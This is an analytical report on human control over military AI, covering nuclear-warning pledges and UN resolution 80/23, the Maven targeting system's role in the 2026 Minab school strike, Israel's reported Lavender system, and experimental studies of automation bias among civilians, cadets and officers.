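Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". A positive action is something a person must do, such as turning a key, as opposed to failing to press a stop button. The section also covers safeguards on the weapons and checks that an order is genuine. These provisions protect against machines inventing a presidential decision or carrying one out wrongly, but not against a false warning to the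 president. The section does not specify what happens if an agency ignores it.

In April 2023, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu proposed an earlier, stronger bill that would have banned federal spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. That bill was also about launch, and Congress did not pass it. Lawmakers are negotiating the defence bill for 2027 and could still use it to strengthen section 1638.

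The executive branch seems unlikely to clarify the matter in a new posture review. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that he did not plan one and that the public policy of Trump's first term was "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*. He was referring to the 2018 review, which predates the human-in-the-loop sentence.

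However, the Pentagon is revising its guidance on using nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association (2026) reported in August that the new version will put more emphasis on tactical weapons and limited strikes. This could make forecasts more important. In an all-out missile attack, a president would rely mainly on satellites and radars. But when considering a limited nuclear strike during a regional war, the president would also want to know what the enemy's conventional forces will do next, which radar cannot predict.

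### What other nuclear powers promise

Britain and France committed to human control over "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use in August 2022, in a joint paper with the United States for that year's NPT conference. Britain had already promised that June to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons, however it used AI in its strategic systems. The June promise covers the prime minister's authority over the weapons but doesn't clearly cover the evidence given to the prime minister, which the joint paper addresses by including "informing". France cited the 2022 commitment in its report to the 2026 conference.

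China's best-known promise is its November 2024 agreement, made by Xi Jinping and Biden, that people must stay in control of "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The agreement was significant because the two governments agreed on little else about nuclear arms, but it was a political statement about one decision. A Chinese president who ordered a launch because of a faulty AI warning would not have broken it. In a white paper of November 2025, China added that people must take ultimate responsibility and that relevant weapons systems must be under human control, but this doesn't address AI warnings either.

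Russia told the 2026 NPT conference that human involvement and judgment play a "decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons, with strict oversight by its highest leaders. This statement is broad enough to include warning but too vague to test, and Russia seems to prefer it that way. In comments to the UN on military AI, it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them. That objection is reasonable, but Russia has not offered a clearer definition.

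India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that decisions on nuclear weapons would remain under human control. An Indian delegate repeated the principle at the UN in October and acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" (News India Times, 2026). Neither statement mentioned nuclear warning. Pakistan supports meaningful human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It has also endorsed the "informing and executing" formula in the outcome document of a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea. The Arms Control Association lists no such statement from Israel or North Korea.

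| Rule or pledge | Covers the order to launch? | Covers the warning before it? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US posture review, 2022 | Yes | Yes, through "informing" | Policy |
| US framework on AI, 2024 | Yes | Yes, through "informing" | Bound agencies until its apparent repeal in 2026 |
| US defence act, fiscal year 2025 | Yes, its execution | No | Statute, but only a statement of policy |
| US report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Yes | Yes, with looser wording | Political |
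| British and French pledge, 2022 | Yes | Yes, through "informing" | Political |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Yes | No | Political |
| Chinese white paper, 2025 | Yes, through control of weapons | No | Political |
| Russian report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Yes | Perhaps | Political |
| Indian statements, 2026 | Yes | No | Political |

Countries have not turned even the pledges that cover nuclear warning into shared procedures. According to the Arms Control Association, the nuclear powers have no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations and are not actively discussing how to put the principle of human control into practice.

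### The General Assembly's demand

Non-nuclear states tried to start a discussion of AI in nuclear command at the UN in 2025. UN records list Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico as the sponsors of a draft resolution on the subject, which the General Assembly adopted on 1 December as resolution 80/23, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* names the opponents: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

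The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) "demands" that humans maintain control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including systems with AI, until states have eliminated the weapons. The Assembly also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that affirm this, put it into practice and ensure that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It wants states to develop common understandings and confidence-building measures. Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding.

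The demand applies to systems, so it is broader than the Biden-Xi statement, which applies to one decision. The text does not name early warning, but RSIS counts situational awareness among the functions of nuclear command systems, and under that definition the demand covers the satellites and radars. The preamble supports this reading because it expresses the Assembly's concern about distortions in "decision-making environments" and shorter response times, as well as the launch itself.

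The clause on initiating decisions is ambiguous. Most readers will take it to mean that software must not decide to use nuclear weapons, but read literally, it could also cover an automatic alarm that forces a president to decide within minutes. If the sponsors intended the literal reading, they would have to explain how any warning system could comply, since an alarm is useless if it never prompts a decision.

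The rule is harder to apply to forecasts from outside the nuclear system. RYAN belonged to an intelligence service and did not control any weapons, so the resolution would probably not have covered it. RSIS would not call it AI, because its definition covers systems trained on large datasets and excludes those with pre-programmed rules. The resolution might not cover a forecast about country B's landing ships either, although that forecast could reach a president in the same briefing as a satellite warning. The word "informing" is vague, but it covers these cases better.

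### Why the nuclear powers did not support it

In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), the United States, Britain and France jointly complained that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and repeated their commitment to human control over "informing and executing" decisions. The complaint has some merit, because the benefits the Assembly mentioned all concern disarmament, such as better verification, and it did not mention that AI might catch a false alarm. But the three countries were already promising much of what the Assembly demanded, so they could have supported the demand and expressed regret about the preamble.

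RSIS suggests that nuclear powers had another motive, to avoid creating expectations that other states could hold them to. The American vote against a companion resolution on military AI in general fits this explanation. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States said the resolution risked leading to a "global governance regime" with central control over the technology. The United States had voted for a similar resolution a year earlier.

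Supporters also gave the nuclear powers some reason to worry about the demand's scope. Zimbabwe (2025) understood it to require "total and uncompromised human control". No nuclear power has or could have that control over its warning systems. Satellites detect heat and computers pass on the data without anyone approving each step, because waiting for approvals would use up the time that the president needs. A demand for oversight is easier to meet, since it allows automatic detection as long as people can check and reject the result. The resolution asks for both control and oversight without defining either.

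According to RSIS, Russia argued that the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly did. Those states are not having that discussion, which makes the argument less persuasive. China abstained for reasons similar to those of the other nuclear powers, according to RSIS. Pakistan had different reasons. It thought the text ignored risks outside nuclear command systems, as well as differences in how nuclear states run those systems and what they disclose about them. Pakistan's first objection is a good one, and RYAN is an example of such a risk.

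### The second attempt, in 2026

The Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for the session that began in September 2026. India's October statement was part of that debate, but by early December no successor to resolution 80/23 was publicly known. Earlier in the year, the NPT review conference had failed to agree on a final document (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, 2026, *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*). The American, French and Russian promises on human control therefore remained in separate national reports, each with its own wording.

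The clearest recent text on warning is a declaration by states without nuclear weapons. On 4 December 2026, the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 75 countries have ratified, called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. Their declaration specifically mentions AI in "early warning systems" and in command, control and communication, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

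## The Maven system in the 2026 Iran war

The officers who faced nuclear false alarms had one warning to judge and could telephone a radar station. In the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, including a primary school. Staff had prepared the targets with the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Defense Department. Maven recommends targets and people approve them, so it meets the usual promise of human control.

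### From sensor feed to strike order

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents to describe the resulting software. Maven puts drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals and documents on one map, along with the positions of US forces and civilians. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs operations in the Middle East, was drawing on 179 data sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, estimated that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

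Targets get into the system by two routes. In the first, image-recognition models search live drone or satellite pictures and draw a yellow box around anything that resembles a target, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. The second route, by which the Minab school entered the system, starts from a list. Hvylya's *Palantir's Maven system plans Iraq-scale operations with a fraction of the staff* reports that Centcom's intelligence staff keep a database of thousands of potential targets, as well as "no strike" lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Someone has already labelled each site in the target database, perhaps years ago, so it can enter the plan without a detection step.

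| Stage | What Maven does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Labels objects in live images | An analyst confirms or rejects each label |
| Nomination | Sorts potential targets and recommends priorities | Targeting staff choose which to put forward |
| Weapon matching | Ranks aircraft and missiles by time, distance and fuel | A "weaponeer" picks the munition |
| Review | Presents the combined information | Lawyers and commanders approve or reject the target |
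| Strike | Transmits the order and displays the results | An officer gives the order and a crew launches |

People approve something different at each stage. A weaponeer can choose the right missile for a two-storey building without knowing who is inside. A lawyer normally judges the target as the file describes it. Somebody has to compare the file with the actual site, but once the site is in the database, that check may not happen again unless someone requests it.

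### What language models add

Maven used Anthropic's Claude as its language model during the war, even while the department was trying to remove the company from its supply chain. According to CSIS, staff can question such a model in plain language, give it documents to analyse, and have it look for patterns in thousands of detections. A former Maven technology chief said the models also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. This is the closest Maven comes to forecasting threats, but Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) found it unclear exactly how US forces were using the system in Iran.

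A source familiar with the department's use of Claude told The Independent that the model helps staff get through large volumes of intelligence reports and does not decide what to strike. This is probably accurate, but a summary can still affect the decision. An analyst who reads a one-page summary instead of forty reports will not see how old each report is unless the summary includes the dates.

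An anonymous official quoted by CSIS said that image recognition made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it another five times faster. The Kurdish outlet Rudaw, citing the Washington Post, reported that Maven went from fewer than 100 targets a day before AI to 5,000 a day with language models. Both accounts imply an increase of about fifty times, so they may well share a source and shouldn't be counted as independent confirmations.

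### Thirteen thousand targets

Stanley (2026), the department's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May in *Written Statement for the Record* that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also said that the time to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. He defined neither measure. Seconds are enough for software to rank the nearest aircraft, but not for a lawyer to read a target file. He did not mention Minab in the statement.

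Centcom's target count had passed 13,000 by 9 April, or about 320 a day over 41 days, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. If Maven can process 5,000 targets a day, it could have produced them many times faster than US forces could hit them. In that case, target preparation no longer limited the pace of the campaign, and commanders could have spent some of the time saved on checking targets.

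Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, said that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, what not to shoot and when, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. In remarks carried by DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, he also praised AI tools for cutting work that took hours or days to seconds. He didn't explain in either remark how long reviewers had or what they saw.

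Nobody has published how many people reviewed the 13,000 Iran targets or how many hours they worked, so we cannot calculate the average review time per target. The nearest figure comes from Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer. Rudaw reports his claim that targeting 1,000 sites took 50 to 100 analysts six months for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and one person two weeks in 2026. He gave no daily hours, but a person working 12 hours a day for 14 days would have spent about ten minutes on each target. With eight-hour days and weekends off, that falls to less than five minutes. The 2003 analysts, working 40 hours a week, would have spent at least 50 hours on each target.

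Sankar has software to sell, and he may have counted only target preparation, not the later reviews. CSIS cites a similar comparison from Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. CSIS also asserts that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rate for either group.

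### What is known about the Minab strike

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Iranian state media gave a higher toll. The officer in charge of the Pentagon's inquiry submitted his report in April, but the Pentagon had not released it by late September. Most of what is known about its contents comes from anonymous officials.

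There is good evidence that the missiles were American. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that the US military had preliminarily found the United States responsible. Stewart and Ali had reported the week before, in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, that Israel and the United States were striking different parts of Iran, with US forces attacking naval targets in the south. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC).

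Satellite images and the officials' accounts give the building this history:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Images show the building inside the military compound |
| 2016–2017 | A fence, then walls and separate entrances, divide it from the base |
| 2018 | Images show painted walls, a football pitch and play markings |
| 2019 | A US analyst records the changes in a tool with no link to the targeting database |
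| After 2019 | Staff review the building several more times, and nobody updates the database |
| 28 February 2026 | US missiles hit it as an IRGC facility |

The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) first reported the analyst's note and the later reviews. The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* notes that the school had a website and appeared under its own name on online maps.

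The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. But the walls and the football pitch were already there in 2019, seven years before the strike. Either the images were older than that and officials failed to get newer ones, or the images did show the school and officials failed to look at them carefully enough to recognise it.

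In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon's targeting systems carried warnings that some records on Iran were out of date and needed review, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Three sources said that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway, and two of them gave "expediency" as the reason and said this contributed directly to the Minab strike. US officials neither confirmed nor denied it. If the sources are right, commanders knew they were relying on old information and accepted the risk, so the note in the wrong system was not the only problem.

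### What part AI played

Nobody has shown that an AI model mistook the school for a base. People had classified the site as an IRGC facility years earlier, and staff fed that record into Maven with the other potential targets. Maven's recommended targets for the first day included the site. Just Security notes that officials have not publicly attributed the strike to an AI error. Semafor's headline goes further: "Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike."

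The officials in the Bloomberg investigation described a less clear-cut failure, in which some Centcom staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for data quality or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike. Both accounts could be true. If staff thought the software would warn them about old records, they would take the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound, even though the software had produced no false output. It is unclear where they got this expectation.

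AI also made it easier to work at the speed the administration demanded. Officials said Maven did in several minutes much of the target-list preparation that used to take staff hours. But political leaders shortened the time for finalising targets by ordering an overwhelming first strike, and using Maven did not require anyone to spend the saved hours on more strikes.

Defense Secretary Hegseth had also cut the staff who might have asked about the site. Centcom's civilian-harm team fell from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the school. Such reviews had become routine, although the rules did not require them. The officials weren't sure that a review would have raised questions. A team that mapped the civilians around the base would almost certainly have found a school with a website, but with a thousand other targets to review, it might never have reached this one.

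Since the strike, Palantir has added a function that searches the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies and for facts that would disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work says it has already caught some anomalies. The function could help a great deal if it compares new images with old ones. If it reads only the databases that Maven already uses, it would have missed the analyst's 2019 note, and staff would have even more reason to trust a record it had not flagged.

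Three senior Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate an AI targeting platform's reported use of outdated data at Minab. In the same letter, reported in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, they cited a second incident. US Special Operations Command Pacific reportedly distributed intelligence containing false AI-generated information, which allegedly led to an interdiction operation that the military then aborted. Nobody has independently established either failure. The second would be closer to a bad threat forecast than anything at Minab, because the false information would have affected what commanders believed before anyone proposed a target.

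### What the government and its critics say

The Defense Department's public position has hardly changed since March. Hegseth announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Centcom and insisted that the United States never targets civilians, as reported in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. Spokespeople have since declined to comment while the investigation continues. Cooper promised Congress transparency in May. President Trump, who at first blamed Iran, said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

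Hegseth's statement answers an accusation of deliberate attack. The inquiry is mainly about whether his forces checked what they were attacking.

On 16 September, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing in Washington. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists five witnesses, who came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None came from the department or Palantir, so the hearing is better evidence of what outside experts fear than of what happened at Centcom. Amnesty had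 already called the strike unlawful and asked investigators to examine whether AI had played a role.

The next day, a UN fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike at Lamerd, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission said US forces had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, a failure that "went beyond negligence". Its report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than the proof a criminal court would need.

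### When approval counts as verification

The mission's wording comes from the duty of precautions in Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. "Feasible" generally means practicable in the circumstances, including military circumstances. The duty applies to planners as well as to whoever gives the final order, so it covers the use of software at a headquarters, where Directive 3000.09 probably does not apply. The duty sets no maximum age for data.

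Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence in itself shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. This goes slightly too far, since old information is sometimes the best available and sometimes perfectly good. A seven-year-old picture of a runway is still useful, though a picture of a mobile launcher may be useless within hours. A more practical test is whether the reviewer could have discovered that the file was wrong. If not, the reviewer's approval added nothing to the software's recommendation.

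To pass that test, a reviewer needs the date on which someone last observed whatever makes the site military, not just the date of the last review. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times after 2019, so a recent review date could have made the record look current even though the evidence was old. As a hypothetical example, if one in 200 buildings on a target list changed to civilian use each year, about 34 buildings in a list of 1,000 would have changed after seven years without new observations, and the reviewer could not tell from the file which ones.

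The reviewer also needs to know where the label came from. Maven may draw on more than 150 sources, but a building's military status can still rest on one old entry. Stanley praised the system for giving everyone from front-line operators to the president a shared view. But a shared view can also spread one error to everyone, as happened in 1980 when a NORAD computer sent false missile counts to several command centres, so a second officer who looks at the same label doesn't confirm it.

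A bill described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) would, for five years, require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. This requirement might not have saved the school. People had made the old classification, so a commander could have checked Maven's recommendation against it and found that the two agreed. The bill would be more effective if it required a source that was recent and independent of the record used to nominate the target.

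Recorded doubts must also reach the reviewer. Somebody in the US government had the analyst's 2019 remark, which was the information a reviewer needed, but it was no use to a commander who never saw it. The same was true of the airliner's altitude on the consoles of the Vincennes. A reviewer who sees a doubt must be able to take the target off the list until someone has resolved it.

Reviewers didn't need to investigate all 1,000 buildings afresh before a surprise attack. Semafor's sources said that reviewers had little reason to doubt the site unless they compared current satellite images with older ones. If that comparison takes ten minutes, 1,000 sites would take about 167 hours, or a little over eight hours each for 20 analysts. Some cases would need longer, and new images might not be available for every site. But the building could not move, and the United States chose the day the war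 began. The naval base next door could have stayed on the target list while someone checked the school.

The people who launched the missiles probably had no realistic way to verify the target. A similar problem arose in 1999, long before Maven, when an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because intelligence staff had misidentified the building and their databases lacked the embassy's new address. A committee set up by the war-crimes prosecutor for the former Yugoslavia concluded that the aircrew should not be held responsible for being given the wrong target. The last person in the sequence is often the least able to verify the target, so rules that focus on the final order protect civilians poorly.

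### Lavender in Gaza

The reports on Israel's Lavender system describe a different kind of mistake, because Lavender scored people, while Maven passed on an old label for a building. The main account is an April 2024 article by Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, which the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission placed on the record of its September hearing. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army used its output even though a sample check had found it wrong in about 10% of cases.

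One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. At that pace, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, 3,700 of the names would be wrong, and most of those would pass the check, because confirming that a target is a man doesn't verify that he is a fighter.

The Israeli military rejected this description. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it is lawful. Such an examination could count as verification if the analysts had the time and the original evidence. The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because the officers were describing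 practice and the military was largely describing its rules. Logs showing how long analysts spent on each name and what material they opened could settle much of the dispute.

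## Do human reviewers catch a machine's errors?

Nobody has a full list of Lavender's mistakes, so even complete logs would not show how many its analysts missed. Experimenters avoid this problem by planting wrong advice and counting how many people follow it. So far, people have followed bad AI advice less often than many critics of military AI assume. But most of the evidence comes from short surveys, and some of the published percentages are easy to misread.

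### How researchers count two opposite errors

Automation bias takes two forms. People make errors of commission when they act on wrong advice, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no warning. If staff missed the old record on the Minab school because they expected Maven to flag it, that was an error of omission. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgment.

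In the usual test, a person gives an answer, sees the machine's advice and then gives a final answer. Switching from a right answer to a wrong one counts as automation bias. Sticking to a wrong answer despite right advice counts as algorithm aversion. One reviewer can easily do both. Suppose she is checking satellite images for rocket launchers, and the software disagrees with her first answer 100 times. These counts are invented:

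| | She switches | She keeps her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Software right (60 images) | 30 (correct use) | 30 (algorithm aversion) |
| Software wrong (40 images) | 10 (automation bias) | 30 (correct rejection) |

She followed 25% of the wrong advice and refused 50% of the right advice. She got 60 answers right, the same number as if she had accepted all the advice, but she made different mistakes. Nobody could work out either error rate from her overall switching rate of 40%. The table also leaves out any images on which she and the software made the same mistake, because she had no reason to switch.

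### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) tested about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Its first author, Michael Horowitz, is the former Pentagon official who spoke to reporters about the 2023 weapons directive.

Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary. They practised five times with feedback and no time limit, then did ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and either ten or seven seconds to look. After most rounds they received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still in testing. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

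People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. They switched most often for human advisers when the advisers were supposedly well tested, but more often for AI advisers when the advisers were still in testing, perhaps because they assumed that even an unfinished algorithm would do better than a trainee.

The best-known result is that the estimated chance of switching answers on AI advice rose and then fell with knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20% among people with the least, 25% among those who knew a little, and 16% among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their understanding. The estimate for the most knowledgeable people rests on a small group, and only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI entirely correctly. The estimates also include switches on both right and wrong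 advice, so they measure reliance on AI rather than mistakes.

Many participants could hardly do the task. On average they got 53% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have scored 50%. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow advice from a well-tested system, so some of the participants' switching was probably sensible.

### The cadets at West Point

*What is Human in Judgment?* reports a study in which Horowitz, Kahn and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same task to cadets at the US Military Academy in May 2025. The director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey. It typically took 12 minutes and earned them a very small number of bonus points. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 respondents from the 2022 nine-country survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

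The cadets compared each aircraft's wing taper, wing tips and tail with a guide. After giving an answer, a cadet might read that an extensively tested AI algorithm had identified the aircraft as friendly. The screen then repeated the cadet's own answer and asked for a final one. In easy rounds, cadets could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. The researchers left hard rounds out of the error count because one of the three features was completely hidden.

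| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of easy rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as an estimated share of easy rounds where that advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch to right AI advice, as a share of easy rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The 9.0% and 3.9% appear to be shares of all easy rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. The estimates of 18.2% and 8.3% are more useful because they cover only rounds in which somebody could have followed wrong advice, and they adjust for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets' 8.3% is based on only about 20 bad switches, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.4% to 12.1%, but the gap between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

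The aversion figures are less reliable. If the advice was right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, they "rejected" correct advice in 229 of about 258 rounds, or nearly 90%. But the cadets had got 77% of the practice rounds right, so most of them probably already had the right answer and had nothing to change. The researchers concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from the cadets' confidence in their own first answers. So their finding that aversion was much more common than automation bias is weak. They also cite the Vincennes as a case of aversion, although its Aegis system could not identify an aircraft's type.

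The most important measure for human control is how often people ended up with the right answer after wrong advice. A cadet who had already made the same mistake as the AI also failed to catch it. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate in these rounds as in practice, then out of 100 wrong recommendations, 23 would have matched the cadet's own mistake, and about 8 would have led the cadet to abandon a right answer. The cadets would have caught the other 69. By the same rough calculation, the public would have caught 34.

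The paper is inconsistent about how often people switched overall. The text gives 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public, counting human and AI advisers together, while the summary tables give 14% and 23%. In both sets of figures, cadets switched a little over half as often as the public.

The cadets' AI education may explain the difference between them and the public, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all cadets about AI, and they scored nearly twice as high as the public on AI knowledge. They were also more sceptical. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while the public clearly leaned towards agreeing. But when the researchers tested several possible explanations together, only belonging to the West Point group had a significant effect. AI background, trust in AI and practice scores did not. The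 West Point group also contained far more men, had military training and took the survey three years later, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar.

Ignoring the advice was also the best strategy in the experiment, because advice that is right half the time in a choice between friend and enemy is no better than a coin toss. With software that was right 95% of the time, the same reluctance would cause errors. But reliable software can make people less careful. According to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which the West Point researchers cite, people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. An analyst who has seen a hundred correct launcher labels may therefore check the next one less carefully than the cadets checked the advice in a 12-minute survey.

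### Experiments on serving officers

Experienced officers also express doubts about AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology in a large war and rated how much they trusted it. The descriptions randomly varied the technology's purpose, precision, autonomy and regulation, and the number of civilians it killed and soldiers it saved.

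On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. At the highest level of civilian deaths, it dropped to 0.47. International regulation raised trust by about 0.1 compared with no regulation. One officer wrote that they would "never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is".

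Lushenko argues that these results contradict claims that soldiers defer uncritically to machines. The results show that officers hold considered opinions about AI, but the officers never received a recommendation that could be right or wrong. An officer who is sceptical of AI in general could still miss a false entry on a target list. The sample also seems to have been small. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), a commentary on what appears to be the same survey, reports nearly 100 responses from a convenience sample, meaning officers who were easy to reach.

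A much larger Israeli study came closer to real targeting. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a military targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were strongly averse to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, according to the study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, and he reports no evidence of automation bias.

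The experiment compared approval of human and AI recommendations, and the published descriptions mention no deliberately false targets. If reviewers approved 95% of strikes proposed by humans and 90% of those proposed by AI, they would count as averse to AI even though they approved nearly every strike. The study is good evidence that Israeli personnel do not automatically prefer a machine's judgment to a colleague's, but it does not show whether they would catch a wrong name from Lavender in 20 seconds.

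The Australian Army Research Centre describes an experiment that put people in realistic simulations and recorded their decisions about lethal force, instead of relying on surveys alone. The findings suggest that users may sometimes disregard a decision-support system's data. If so, a commander could install good software and get little benefit from it. An outside inspector who saw a person reject the software's advice might also wrongly conclude that human control was working.

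### What might help reviewers

Training probably helps with some errors. In an experiment with a simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Such training might therefore teach staff to question a false alert but not to look for what the software has missed. The curve from Horowitz and Kahn also suggests that a little knowledge of AI may increase reliance on it, so a one-hour briefing could do more harm than good. This is not established, because the curve compares different people and does not track how anyone changes during a course.

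Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The young civilians hardly reacted to the difference. The description had no connection with whether the advice was right in this experiment, so it did not help people spot errors. The West Point researchers see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it is usually sensible to prefer a tested tool. But a headquarters would do better to display the software's actual false-alarm rate in similar conditions than to say how far it has been tested, if it had enough past cases to calculate the rate.

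The effect of explanations is harder to assess. When the Israeli researchers gave participants more detail about the information behind a recommendation, the gap between human and AI advice disappeared. This would help if the AI was right, but if it was wrong, the extra detail might have made the error more convincing. Neither Shereshevsky nor the abstract reports whether participants became better at rejecting bad strikes. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites mixed evidence on this point. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI, whereas designs that prompt users to verify the advice work best.

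One such design makes reviewers commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Every participant in both aircraft studies had to do this, so the cadets' 8.3% includes any benefit it brings. An analyst who first sees an image with Maven's yellow box around a supposed launcher has not committed to an answer beforehand. She might do worse than the cadets, but the aircraft studies had no comparison group that saw the advice first.

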